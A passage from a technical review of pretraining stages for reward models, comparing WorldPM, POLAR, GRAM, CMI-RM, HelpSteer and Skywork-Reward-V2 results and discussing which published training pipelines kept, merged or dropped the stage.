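### Reinforcement learning with the pretrained model

Wang and colleagues also tested the pretraining stage in reinforcement learning. They trained two 72B preference models on Alibaba's in-house preference data, one with this stage and one without. They then used each one to provide the reward when training the language model QwQ-32B with GRPO. In this method, the language model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

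| Test | Without the stage | With the stage | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house code | 56.63 | 64.51 | 7.88 |
| In-house instruction following | 61.19 | 66.22 | 5.03 |
| In-house creative writing | 73.52 | 78.07 | 4.55 |
| In-house mathematics | 60.06 | 62.37 | 2.31 |
| In-house open question answering | 70.32 | 71.42 | 1.10 |
| Arena Hard | 91.06 | 93.13 | 2.07 |
| Alpaca Eval | 90.90 | 91.04 | 0.14 |
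| MT-Bench | 8.56 | 8.62 | 0.06 |

All eight scores improved, which is better evidence than the mixed accuracy results. The abstract gives in-house gains of "4% to 8%", which covers three of the five in-house sets, while mathematics and open question answering gained less. These gains are in percentage points, whereas the 5% claimed for fine-tuning was relative. In relative terms, the gain on code is 14%.

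Wang and colleagues report one run of each kind and don't say how large the in-house preference data or test sets are. An AI judge probably did the scoring, since the in-house tests follow Arena Hard's method. I therefore trust the direction of the results more than the size of any one gain.

Code gained the most, but developers now have other options there. Wang and colleagues point out that, since 2021, accurate rule-based rewards have replaced reward models in much of mathematics and coding, and that retrieval helps to check facts. Reward models remain indispensable where nobody can write down a rule, such as in creative writing. In these subjective domains, more votes did not lower the loss, and Wang and colleagues expect better annotation to help more than additional pretraining data. Still, writing improved by 4.55 points, a solid gain on a subjective task and a reason not to be too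 pessimistic.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, a July 2025 paper from another team, compares its own reward model, POLAR, with five existing ones, including the released 72B WorldPM model fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. Each reward model was used to train four different assistants with reinforcement learning, and the table gives the assistants' average scores on 20 benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-27B was the best of the four existing models other than WorldPM.

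| Assistant | Before training | Skywork-Reward-27B | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3, 8B | 56.5 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 47.4 | 49.4 | 49.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 55.0 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 64.5 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 70.5 |

WorldPM beat the other existing reward models every time, though by only 0.2 points for Llama. It was also far larger than any of them, and the study didn't test a version without the pretraining stage, so its lead may not come from pretraining on votes. POLAR did better than WorldPM, but it compares each answer with a reference answer, which WorldPM isn't given. The study is also not fully independent, because three of its researchers worked on WorldPM.

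The averages also don't show that scores fell in some categories. With WorldPM as the reward, the 7B Qwen assistant improved from 26.5 to 35.7 on general tasks and from 53.8 to 59.5 on reasoning, but it dropped 1.8 points on coding and 2.5 on knowledge.

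## Pretraining on model-written or machine-labelled comparisons

Forum votes are free, but they exist only for text that people have voted on. In 2021, Askell and colleagues also tried pairs that need only one human-written text, keeping the better comment from each Reddit pair and having a model write the worse one.

### A model's comment in place of the worse one

Askell et al. (2021) first fine-tuned a language model of about 3 billion parameters to imitate the better comment in each Reddit pair. They then replaced every worse comment with a sample from that model, so the number of pairs stayed the same. Models pretrained on these pairs did much better on HellaSwag than models pretrained on the ordinary Reddit pairs, and somewhat better on Learn to Summarize. On the five Ethics tasks, neither did consistently better.

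Askell and colleagues suspected that the difference came from who wrote the test texts, since models wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings and many of the summaries. A network that has learned to recognise model writing can pick the right HellaSwag ending without knowing much about everyday life. This ability helps less with summaries, because both texts in a pair often come from models. In those pairs, it helps only if the summary with more of the faults typical of model writing is also the one rated worse.

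Any good piece of human text can be paired with a model-written replacement, without any votes. The label then records which text a person wrote, which is not quite the same as which one readers prefer. The two probably agreed most of the time in 2021, when a 3-billion-parameter model wrote worse comments than Reddit's better contributors. With a much stronger model, many of the replacements would be better than the original comments, and their labels would be wrong.

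A separate experiment in the 2021 paper shows that recognising machine text is a poor substitute for judging quality. The researchers left a third of a set of pretraining passages unchanged. In another third, a 13-billion-parameter model continued the passage from some point, and in the rest it wrote the whole text. They then trained networks to predict whether a person or the model wrote each token. These detectors did much worse at ranking 100 candidate answers per question on a few language benchmarks than the language model's own probabilities.

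The researchers argued that this was the wrong way to use a detector. Suppose half of all tokens come from people. If a person would write a given token with probability P and the model with probability Q, an ideal detector gives

D = P / (P + Q), so D / (1 − D) = P / Q.

If a detector gives an 80% probability that a person wrote the token, it implies that people are four times as likely as the model to write it. Multiplying the model's probability Q by 4 gives an estimate of P. Ranking by this estimate, which combines the detector and the language model, could beat ranking by the language model alone. So a detector's output is much more useful for correcting one particular model than as a score on its own.

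### Three later replacements for votes

Three projects from 2025 and 2026 follow the 2021 order of pretraining on a large, cheap corpus and then fine-tuning on labelled comparisons, but they change what the corpus contains. POLAR, the reward model from *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, is pretrained to tell which language model wrote a response. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) pretrains on unlabelled pairs of responses. *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) pretrains CMI-RM, a reward model for generated music, on pairs that another AI model labelled.

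| Reward model | Pretraining task | Pretraining data | Source of the labels | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR | Match a response to a reference by the same model | 0.94 or 3.6 trillion tokens, depending on model size | A record of which model wrote what | 150,000 prompts with three responses each, ranked by people |
| GRAM | Write two responses to a prompt, one after the other | 400,000 response pairs | None needed | Labelled pairs from the same collection |
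| CMI-RM | Score the preferred piece of music higher | 110,000 pairs | The AI model Qwen3-Omni | 6,647 human-rated samples |

CMI-RM's pretraining stage is the closest to the original, since it uses the pairwise loss on ordinary preference pairs. GRAM's pretraining stage involves no preferences, and its loss is next-token prediction.

### POLAR and the reference answer

Besides the prompt and the candidate response, POLAR reads a reference response, and its score measures how well the two responses match. For each pretraining example, one language model writes two responses to the same prompt, A1 and A2, and a different model writes a third, B1. With A1 as the reference, the loss is

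loss = log(1 + exp(score of B1 given A1 − score of A2 given A1)).

This is the usual pairwise loss, except that the preferred text is the one by the same writer as the reference. The labels require no human judgment and are always correct.

The case for this objective starts from reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing response y, r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible assistant writes y with probability

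π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant.

The reward for a response thus measures how much more likely the desired assistant is to write it than the starting assistant. The 2021 detectors estimated the same kind of ratio for single tokens. This suggests that a network good at telling writers apart could serve as a reward model for any desired assistant, given an example of its writing. However, the training task follows only loosely from the formula, because the network sees one reference response, which gives only a little information about the probabilities of the model that wrote it.

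The corpus contains 3.6 trillion tokens generated by 53 base models, 53 chat models and 78 intermediate checkpoints of a single base model. That is roughly 120 times the number of tokens in the votes used by the 2025 scaling study. Nearly all of the tokens come from base models continuing a random passage, and about 1% come from chat models answering instructions. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter version took 912 Nvidia H800 chips and 175 hours, or about 160,000 chip-hours, while fine-tuning took about 8 chip-hours. These figures exclude the compute used to generate the responses.

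POLAR's developers point out that they needed only 150,000 labelled samples, compared with tens of millions for other reward models, but the comparison is unfair to the others. It counts WorldPM's 15 million forum pairs as labelled data, although the forum votes were free and company staff ranked POLAR's 150,000 examples by hand. It also lists 40 million samples for Skywork-Reward, which the paper itself describes as using 80,000 pairs.

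In fine-tuning, people rank three responses to a prompt. The best one becomes the reference, and the model learns to score the second above the third.

The published ablations separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of the reference answer. Starting from the same base models and the same 150,000 examples, the team trained three kinds of reward model: an ordinary one given no reference, one given the reference but no pretraining, and the full POLAR. The table gives each one's accuracy on human preferences and the average benchmark score of an 8-billion-parameter assistant, InternLM3, after reinforcement learning with that reward. The assistant's average score before reinforcement learning was 56.49.

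| Reward model | Accuracy, 1.8B | Accuracy, 7B | Assistant's score, 1.8B | Assistant's score, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference, no pretraining | 63.3 | 70.8 | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| Reference, no pretraining | 72.6 | 76.5 | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| Reference and pretraining | 74.0 | 76.3 | 62.60 | 63.18 |

Only the difference between the second and third rows isolates the effect of pretraining. Pretraining raises accuracy by 1.4 points for the smaller model and doesn't change it for the larger one, while the reference raises it by 9.3 and 5.7 points. In reinforcement learning, pretraining has the larger effect, adding 3.2 and 2.4 points compared with 1.9 and 1.0 from the reference.

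The POLAR paper's abstract reports that POLAR-7B reached 81.0% accuracy on science and mathematics questions, compared with 54.8% for the best existing reward models, and 85.5% on creative writing, compared with 57.9%. The 7B version without pretraining reached 77.4% and 86.8% on the same tasks. Nearly all of both gains therefore comes from giving the reward model a good answer to compare with, which the existing models either lacked or hadn't learned to use.

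The reward model is still useful even though a developer with reference answers could train the assistant to imitate them directly. Training InternLM3 this way, with the same prompts and references, left its score at 56.44, about where it started, compared with 63.18 when POLAR supplied the reward.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference answers 3 in a single sentence. A candidate identical to the reference scores 0.69, and a reworded correct sentence scores −1.34. A candidate that spells out the word, counts correctly and then answers 3 scores −6.48. The reference's wording with the wrong number scores −9.52. The correct answers score higher than the wrong one, but the model also heavily penalises correct answers written in a different style, as one would expect from a network trained to recognise writers.

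Pretraining on authorship alone is not enough. Before fine-tuning, the 1.8B model averaged 66.3% on human preferences, only slightly better than the 65.5% from using an off-the-shelf OpenAI model to measure how similar the candidate was to the reference. Fine-tuning raised the average to 74.0%.

The team also reports a scaling law. Across five models from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss on unseen authorship examples fell as 0.9 × N^(−0.0425), where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the model's size cuts the loss by about 3%. The fit is very good, but it describes the authorship task, and it is less clear how far it carries over to usefulness as a reward. Going from the 1.8B to the 7B version raised the trained assistant's average score by 3.6 points when the assistant was Llama 3.1, by 1.9 for the 32B Qwen2.5, and by only about 0.6 for the 7B Qwen2.5 and InternLM3.

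### GRAM and unlabelled pairs

GRAM is an ordinary language model that is prompted to pick the better of two responses and answers with the token A or B. Unlike the preference models described so far, it has no added scoring layer. To score a single response, the developer pairs it with a reference response from the language model, runs the comparison in both orders, and averages the two probabilities that the response being scored wins.

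The pretraining stage leaves out the question. Given a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂ from an existing dataset, the model learns to write both:

loss = −log π(y₁, y₂ | x) = −log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x, y₁).

The first term is the ordinary instruction-training objective. The second trains the model to predict one response after reading another, and Wang, Gan and colleagues argue that this gives it some general knowledge of how responses to the same prompt differ. Their 400,000 pairs came from Unified-Feedback, a public collection with preference labels. They ignored the labels in the first stage to simulate unlabelled data, then used them in the second stage to train the model to answer A or B.

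They report that GRAM beat a standard preference model by 11.0 points on RewardBench when both started from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. That comparison changes three things at once, because GRAM also predicts a token instead of a score and also uses label smoothing. With label smoothing, the training target is 90% for the right label and 10% for the wrong one, instead of 100% and 0%. If d is the gap between the model's internal scores for the right and the wrong label, and ε is the 10%, the loss becomes

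loss = log(1 + exp(−d)) + ε × d.

The first term is the pairwise loss. The second grows with the gap d, so the total loss stops falling once d reaches ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2. The pairwise loss alone keeps falling as the gap grows.

The published RewardBench accuracies for the smaller version, based on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, show the effects of the two training changes separately.

| Training | Without label smoothing | With label smoothing |
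|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs only | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| Unlabelled pairs, then labelled pairs | 82.1 | 83.6 |

Pretraining adds 3.3 or 3.4 points, depending on whether smoothing is used, and smoothing adds about 1.5 points with or without pretraining. The largest part of the total gain comes from the switch in architecture, which adds 6.0 points over the 72.8 scored by a standard preference model of the same size. In a separate ablation, GRAM lost 3.9 points without its first stage, which is consistent with the gain from pretraining.

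The gain from GRAM's first stage is puzzling because the stage uses only next-token loss, which had not helped on its own in 2021. The difference may come from the data. The 2021 models trained on more web text of a kind already used in language-model pretraining, whereas GRAM trains on pairs of responses to prompts, much like those it will later have to compare. The second term of the loss, which covers prediction of the second response, also seems to matter. When Wang, Gan and colleagues removed it, RewardBench accuracy fell by 1.9 points, about half the gain from the whole stage.

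An odd result in the same ablation weakens the idea that the first stage teaches comparison. A model trained only in the unlabelled stage, with no preference labels from the researchers, still did comparably well. GRAM started from a Llama model that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. Such a model can judge responses to some extent when asked, so some of GRAM's accuracy must come from the starting model.

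The choice of unlabelled data matters too. In a test on summaries, every model trained on 5,000 labelled summary pairs, and models with an unlabelled stage also trained on 100,000 pairs in that stage.

| Unlabelled pretraining data | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| General, with everything about summarization removed | 67.4 |
| General, including some summaries | 71.6 |
| Summaries only | 74.7 |

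Unrelated text accounts for 10.9 of the 18.2 points between the first row and the last. The first row's 56.5% is suspiciously close to guessing, and a better-tuned baseline would probably narrow the gap. The order of the other three rows is more convincing, because those models differ only in their unlabelled data. That order also contrasts with WorldPM, where the subject of the forum votes made little difference.

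GRAM seems to need far fewer labels. After both general stages, it reached 75.6% with 3,000 labelled summary pairs, while a model trained on all 92,000 reached 77.8%. Most of the gain from unlabelled data came from the first 200,000 pairs.

The team also used the reward models in reinforcement learning and measured how often the trained assistant's answers beat a fixed baseline system's on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge. The assistant won 4.6% of comparisons before reinforcement learning, 8.8% after training with a generative reward model that had label smoothing but no pretraining, and 12.6% after training with GRAM. The two reward models smooth their labels slightly differently, so the comparison mostly, but not fully, isolates the effect of pretraining. As with POLAR, pretraining seems to help reinforcement learning more than the reward model's accuracy alone would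 suggest.

### Machine labels for music

In music, there are almost no human labels to start with. Streaming services have data on which songs people like, but Ma and colleagues point out that this doesn't tell a developer which of two generated clips follows an instruction better. The instruction may be a description, lyrics, a reference recording or a mixture. Their reward model gives separate scores for musical quality and for how well the clip follows the instruction.

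Ma and colleagues generated music with 23 models and commercial services, and asked Qwen3-Omni, an audio-capable AI model, to choose the better clip of each pair on both criteria. Consistency checks reduced the 130,000 pairs to 110,000. They then trained the reward model on these pairs with the pairwise loss. Because the machine labels are noisy, they used label smoothing here as well, twice as strong as GRAM's.

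The fine-tuning set contains 6,647 human-judged samples. Some are pairs in which an expert chose the better clip, and others are single clips rated from 1 to 5. A pairwise loss can't use a single rated clip, so the model learns to predict the rating instead. A curve first maps the model's score to the range from 1 to 5.

The ablation keeps the architecture and the fine-tuning data fixed and changes only the starting point. For music, "from scratch" is less extreme than it would be for a language model, because the encoders that turn sound and text into numbers are already trained and stay frozen. Only about 30 million parameters are new. The first two rows of the table are rank correlations with human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last two are accuracies on human choices.

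| Test | Machine labels only | Human labels only | Machine labels, then human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAM, ratings | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| MusicEval, ratings | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Music Arena, choices of website visitors | 64.3% | 71.3% | 73.4% |
| CMI-Pref, choices of experts | 71.1% | 72.2% | 76.1% |

Pretraining on machine labels raised scores on all four tests. The gains in correlation are very large. The 2.1-point gain on Music Arena is within the margin of error (about ±2.4 points for 1,340 pairs), and the 3.9-point gain on the experts' 500 pairs is borderline. The expert test leaves little room for further improvement, because other annotators who rejudged the pairs agreed with the original labels about 75% of the time.

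Some of the ablation's results are hard to explain. Fine-tuning the pretrained model on MusicEval's own training ratings lowered its correlation with MusicEval's test ratings from 0.51 to 0.35, but adding the expert pairs to the same ratings raised it to 0.83. These swings suggest that a single run of 250 short updates is unreliable, and the paper reports no repeated runs for this comparison. The direction of the results on four tests is therefore better evidence than the size of any one gain.

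A reward model trained only on Qwen3-Omni's labels agreed with the experts on musical quality 70.8% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Qwen3-Omni itself, so it did not simply copy its labeller's faults. One possible reason is that Qwen3-Omni makes many random mistakes, which largely cancel out over 110,000 pairs, and that the consistency checks had already removed some of the worst ones. The frozen music encoders may also capture information about sound that Qwen3-Omni lacks.

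Fine-tuning on human labels then reduced the reward model's agreement with its labeller, Qwen3-Omni, on musical quality from 80.6% to 63.7%. Ma and colleagues also tried adding 40,000 pairs labelled by Google's Gemini, which improved the final model only slightly. For pretraining, the source of the machine labels may therefore matter less than their number, although two labellers are too few to conclude much from.

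### Ratings first or preferences first

The three projects above put cheap data first because it is plentiful. An older study, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), tests whether the order of two stages matters when the amount of data plays little part. Human annotators separately rated two responses to each prompt on a five-point scale, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. After filtering, 6,766 training pairs remained.

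The ratings suit a regression model, which learns to predict the helpfulness rating by minimising the squared error. The preferences suit the pairwise loss, which was tested in three versions. The regular version ignores how strong the preference was. The margin version requires a gap of at least 1, 2 or 3 points between the scores, depending on the strength. The scaled version multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3, so a strong preference counts as much as three slight ones. Training with each version started from either Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters or the same model already trained on the ratings. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

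| Pairwise loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the rating model |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The comparison across each row is clean because the architecture and preference data stay the same. Training on ratings first adds 1.0 to 1.5 points. But the rating model alone scored 93.0, and training it on preferences afterwards improved on that only with the scaled loss, by 0.7 points. With about 3,000 test comparisons, sampling error alone is about 0.9 points either way.

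The reverse order, with preferences first and ratings second, reportedly reached 92.2, which would be worse than ratings alone and 1.5 points worse than the better order. Annotators had a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose two responses had the same helpfulness rating, so preferences capture distinctions that the five-point scale misses. The reverse order may do worse because training on ratings last would push the scores of equally rated responses back together, undoing some of what the model learned from preferences.

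This result resembles the 2021 result with binarized pairs. A rating, like a GOOD or BAD label, is a fairly coarse judgement of one text at a time, and in both cases the coarse judgements worked better than rankings as the first stage of training. Here, however, the same annotators supplied the data for both stages, and their rating differences and preferences agreed closely (correlation 0.90), so the model had no conflicting ranking to unlearn.

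Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also found in early experiments that preferences inferred from the difference between two ratings made comparatively poor training data for the pairwise loss. Forum corpora get their pairs this way. Predicting vote totals directly in pretraining, and saving the pairwise loss for fine-tuning, has a different problem, because a vote total depends on how many people saw the question. Two answers to the same question share most of that audience, so comparing them removes much of its effect, whereas much of what a model learned from predicting totals would be which questions are popular.

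## Which published training pipelines kept, merged or dropped the stage

Pretraining on cheaply collected comparisons improved reward models in most of the experiments so far. Developers' reports on finished reward models are better evidence than these experiments of whether they thought the gain was worth another training run. Some developers kept a separate pretraining stage, some pooled web comparisons with their other preference data, and some apparently used no forum data at all.

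### A separate stage

Anthropic's April 2022 assistant is the best-documented case. Bai and colleagues trained preference models of seven sizes and pretrained all of them on web comparisons before fine-tuning them on human ones. They used the same corpora and learning rates as in 2021 (0.1 times the language-model rate for the web comparisons, then 0.01 times for the human ones). The human comparisons came in three rounds. During the last round, which took about five weeks, Anthropic updated the preference model and the assistant roughly once a week.

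Bai and colleagues retrained the preference model from scratch for each of those updates. "From scratch" probably means from the checkpoint that had already finished the web stage, since repeating the training on millions of web pairs every week would have wasted a lot of compute. If so, they could run the stage once and reuse the result for many rounds of fine-tuning, which is a practical advantage of keeping it separate.

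Stack Exchange votes influenced both the assistant's starting point and the preference model that scored it. Before reinforcement learning, Anthropic trained its language models to behave as if they had been given a long prompt of helpful dialogues. Half of the text for this training came from Stack Exchange, with the question as the user's turn and a top-rated answer as the assistant's.

With no control in the study, nobody can say how many points of accuracy the web stage added, but Bai and colleagues give a formula that shows roughly what a point was worth. For models fine-tuned on the helpfulness data,

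accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 100 billion) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of human comparisons. Doubling the comparisons adds about as much accuracy as quadrupling the model. If the logarithm is the natural one, which the paper doesn't specify, each doubling adds about 1 point. A web stage that added 1 point would then have been worth 80,000 extra comparisons to a developer who already had 80,000, and one that added 2 points would have been worth 240,000. The formula describes models that had all been through the stage, so the slope might differ for models that had not.

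Anthropic may not have considered the stage essential. When Bai and colleagues compared their procedure with those of other laboratories, they named data collection, preference modelling and reinforcement learning as the only essential steps. They may have counted pretraining on web comparisons as part of preference modelling, but they didn't list it separately.

The clearest later case comes from Alibaba, where in May 2025 Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on 15 million Stack Exchange votes before training it on the company's in-house preference data. It produced a better assistant than a reward model trained on the in-house data alone. They call pretraining on votes "a crucial preliminary step" before training on human preference datasets. They also describe the 2021 work as one of the few efforts to use forum votes at scale, which suggests that few developers had adopted the approach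 in the meantime.

Alibaba's first Qwen technical report, from 2023, appears to have included preference-model pretraining under that name. Alibaba's 2025 paper presents the stage as something the team integrated into its existing pipeline, so the stage may be partly a return to an older practice. The 2023 version would have been smaller, and Alibaba could have stopped running the stage in between without announcing it.

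Other developers kept the pretraining stage before fine-tuning but replaced the forum votes. POLAR and GRAM used model-written responses in 2025, and the music reward model CMI-RM used machine-labelled pairs in 2026.

### One pooled training set

A developer can also put web comparisons and purpose-made ones into the same training set, as in the RLHFlow collection of 2024, where about 12% of the pairs seem to be Reddit votes. Meta probably did the same in 2023. The Llama 2 reward models seem to have started on open preference datasets while Meta was still collecting its own labels, but this was not necessarily a separate pretraining stage, because the open data could stay in the mixture once the new labels arrived.

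Pooling works only if the proportions are reasonable. Anthropic had about 50 web pairs for every human comparison, so the human comparisons would have made up less than 2% of an unweighted pool. Training on the web pairs first and the human comparisons last avoids this problem, which hardly arises in a pool where votes make up 12%.

Mixing types of comparison data also gets easier as models grow. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight of the harmlessness data tenfold, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for their smallest model and by 1.5% for the largest. They also trained one preference model on dialogue and summarization comparisons together and found no loss of accuracy on either. These tests didn't involve forum votes, but they suggest that a large network can learn several kinds of preference at once, without training on them in a particular order.

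*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, July 2025) gathered the largest pooled set so far, 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face, and trained on a curated subset of 26 million. Some of the pairs may come from Reddit or Stack Exchange, since public collections of this kind often include forum votes, as RLHFlow's did. Any such votes would have gone through the same checks as every other label.

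The curation has two parts. The first ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs:

1. Human annotators verify a small set of pairs under strict rules. They may use search engines and AI assistants, but have to make the final judgment themselves.
2. A reward model trains on pairs labelled by language models and takes a test on the human-verified ones.
3. For each verified pair, the system looks for similar pairs in the unverified pool, and looks for more of them when the reward model did badly.
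4. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples, and the next round begins.

The number of similar pairs retrieved in the third step depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the answer the human annotator preferred. If p is 0.5 or less, meaning the model does not favor that answer, the system retrieves 8 pairs. Otherwise it retrieves 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is 4 pairs at p = 0.6 and 1 pair at p = 0.95.

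The second part has no human annotators. Two reward models, one from the first part and one trained only on human-verified data, check the remaining tens of millions of pairs. Pairs whose labels match the first model's confident predictions stay in the set unchanged, which avoids labelling them again. More than 95% of the final pairs come from this automatic part. Because the method favours labels that match an existing model's predictions, mistakes shared by the model and the labels will survive.

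Liu and colleagues trained eight reward models on the resulting dataset, using only the ordinary pairwise loss. The 8-billion-parameter model built on Alibaba's Qwen3 averaged 79.3% across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in their comparison, which has 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2%. The strongest of the eight, also with 8 billion parameters, beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks. They report that both the size of the dataset and the quality of its curation contributed to these results.

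The benefit of curation depends on how bad the labels were to begin with. Filtering Stack Exchange votes added only a point or two, but the same filter helped far more on Quora data. A mixture of 40 sources, many of them machine-labelled, is likely to include some with very bad labels.

### No forum comparisons

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, probably never had the stage. Bai and colleagues list differences between its training and theirs, including its extra round of imitation learning and its preference models of at most 6 billion parameters, but the list does not include pretraining on web comparisons. The size of its preference models was not an obstacle, since the 2021 gains began at around 1 billion parameters.

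By 2025, a developer could pay for better labels instead of using forum data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that Nvidia collected from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Three to five people judged each pair independently. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and software engineering experience to judge code. For each pair, Nvidia kept the three judgments that agreed best. It dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart and left ties out of training.

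Nvidia describes a single training step for its reward model. Training starts from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, and uses a pairwise loss that gives strong preferences more weight. Nvidia also trained the same starting model on older datasets, which allows a direct comparison of the data.

| Training set | Pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
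| HelpSteer3, languages other than English | 8,063 | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3, English | 32,413 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, everything | 40,476 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| Skywork-Preference | About 80,000 | 73.6 | 64.9 |

(The counts for the HelpSteer sets include ties and so are slightly larger than the numbers used in training.)

More pairs did not give better models here. The smallest set gave the best score on RM-Bench, the largest gave the worst score on both tests, and the complete HelpSteer3 gave lower scores on both than either of its halves. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia attribute the last result to style. The model trained on English data was much more easily swayed by long answers than the one trained on other languages, and the combined set mixes the two tendencies. Given these results, a developer might not want to add millions of forum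 votes in yet another style.

However, the reward model with the highest benchmark score did not produce the best results in reinforcement learning. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 62.4 on Arena Hard before reinforcement learning, 69.8 after training with the non-English reward model, and 87.0 after training with the English one. Nvidia's previous reward model, which did much worse on RM-Bench than either, raised the score to 80.7. A developer who judged a pretraining stage by benchmark accuracy alone could similarly overrate or underrate it.

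*T-pro 2.0*, a December 2025 report by the Gen-T Team at the Russian company T-Tech, describes a reward model built from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and trained without human labels, on comparisons that came entirely from language models. Several models answer the same instruction, and their answers compete in a knockout tournament where a model that isn't taking part judges each match. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the team discards the pair if the order affects the verdict. Most matches are between models of similar size, because the reward model would learn little from a match between a large and a small one.

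A tournament produces more pairs than matches. If A beats B in the final, A presumably also beats everyone whom B defeated on the way. With n participants, this gives

(n / 2) × log2(n) pairs from n − 1 matches.

Seven matches among eight answers yield 12 preference pairs, 5 of them inferred, while judging every possible pair would take 28 matches. The inference assumes that preferences are transitive, but Bai and colleagues and other researchers doubt that they always are. The inferred pairs still seem to help, as they raised accuracy on a Russian translation of RewardBench 2 from 53.3% to 58.7% in an ablation with an 8-billion-parameter model.

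Machine labels have some of the same faults as votes. Forum voters favour longer answers. Qwen3-235B, one of the two judges the team tried, had a stronger bias and consistently preferred them regardless of quality. A reward model trained on its verdicts scored 32% on the part of the benchmark that tests whether an answer keeps to the question, compared with 76% for one trained on DeepSeek-V3's verdicts.

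T-pro's finished reward model scored about the same as existing ones on the translated benchmark but did much better at best-of-N sampling. Each reward model picked the best and worst of eight answers to Russian prompts, and an outside judge rated the picks. The gap between the two ratings was 22 points for T-pro's model, 13 for one of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter models and 1 for Nvidia's multilingual model. Part of this lead may come from similar preferences in the judge and T-pro's model, since the team's judge for its Arena tests was a DeepSeek model and an earlier DeepSeek model was one of the candidates for labelling the training data.

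### The record side by side

The table covers the pipelines with enough published detail to compare. The last column counts only training on comparisons, not language-model pretraining or instruction tuning.

| Reward model | Date | Comparison pairs | Who labelled them | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant | April 2022 | About 8 million, then up to 162,000 | Forum voters and Wikipedia editors, then crowdworkers | Two |
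| RLHFlow | 2024 | About 800,000 | GPT-4, people and Reddit voters | One |
| HelpSteer3 | May 2025 | Up to 40,476 | Paid annotators, many of them specialists | One |
| Alibaba's in-house model | May 2025 | 15 million, then an unpublished number | Forum voters, then not stated | Two |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | July 2025 | 26 million | Language models, guided by people | One |
| T-pro 2.0 | December 2025 | Not stated | A language model | One |

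Leading open reward models of 2025 did without preference-model pretraining. The published pipelines don't show a steady decline in its use, though, because the strongest published case for the stage appeared in the same month as HelpSteer3. The models' training datasets differ enormously in size and in who labelled them, so "data-rich" covers several different recipes.

Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course that accompanies the RLHF textbook, also covers the sources of preference data without mentioning a pretraining stage. Lambert writes that in practice almost everyone trains on pairs with one chosen and one rejected response. The lecture cites sources from 2026, so it is a fair guide to what a newcomer would learn today, although it is more about collecting data than the order of training.

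### Reasons for leaving the stage out

None of these developers reports trying the stage and dropping it because it was useless. They give reasons for using other data or for using reward models less, which explain only indirectly why they don't use the stage.

The simplest explanation for dropping the stage is that comparison pairs are no longer scarce. In 2021, forum corpora were much larger than the human-feedback sets. In 2025, Skywork's curated set was 1.7 times as large as Alibaba's corpus of votes. Once language models can label millions of pairs of AI answers, vote data is no longer more plentiful, and the machine-labelled pairs are more like the answers the reward model will have to judge.

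Forum data also has a reputation for being narrow. The Nvidia team lists the Stanford Human Preferences set and a Stack Exchange set among the "specific-domain" collections that came before general ones, and classifies the Stack Exchange set as software engineering. Treating this data as narrow is questionable, because Alibaba's model trained only on the mathematics board did nearly as well on general chat as one trained on the whole site. But developers who think of Stack Exchange as programming data are unlikely to try pretraining a general preference model on it.

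A related reason for leaving out the stage is the belief that data quality is the bottleneck. Liu and colleagues at Skywork found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. Several of these models used altered loss functions, which had not produced consistent gains. They concluded that open reward models had stagnated because the datasets were narrow, machine-labelled or poorly checked, so they put their effort into better labels. An additional training stage would have been another change to the training recipe, and they had found such changes disappointing.

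Reward models are also needed less than they were in 2021. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba say that rules and retrieval do much of the scoring on mathematics, code and facts, and they mention comparison with a reference answer for other tasks that have one. This weakens the case for their own method more than they acknowledge, because votes helped their largest model most on questions with a checkable answer.

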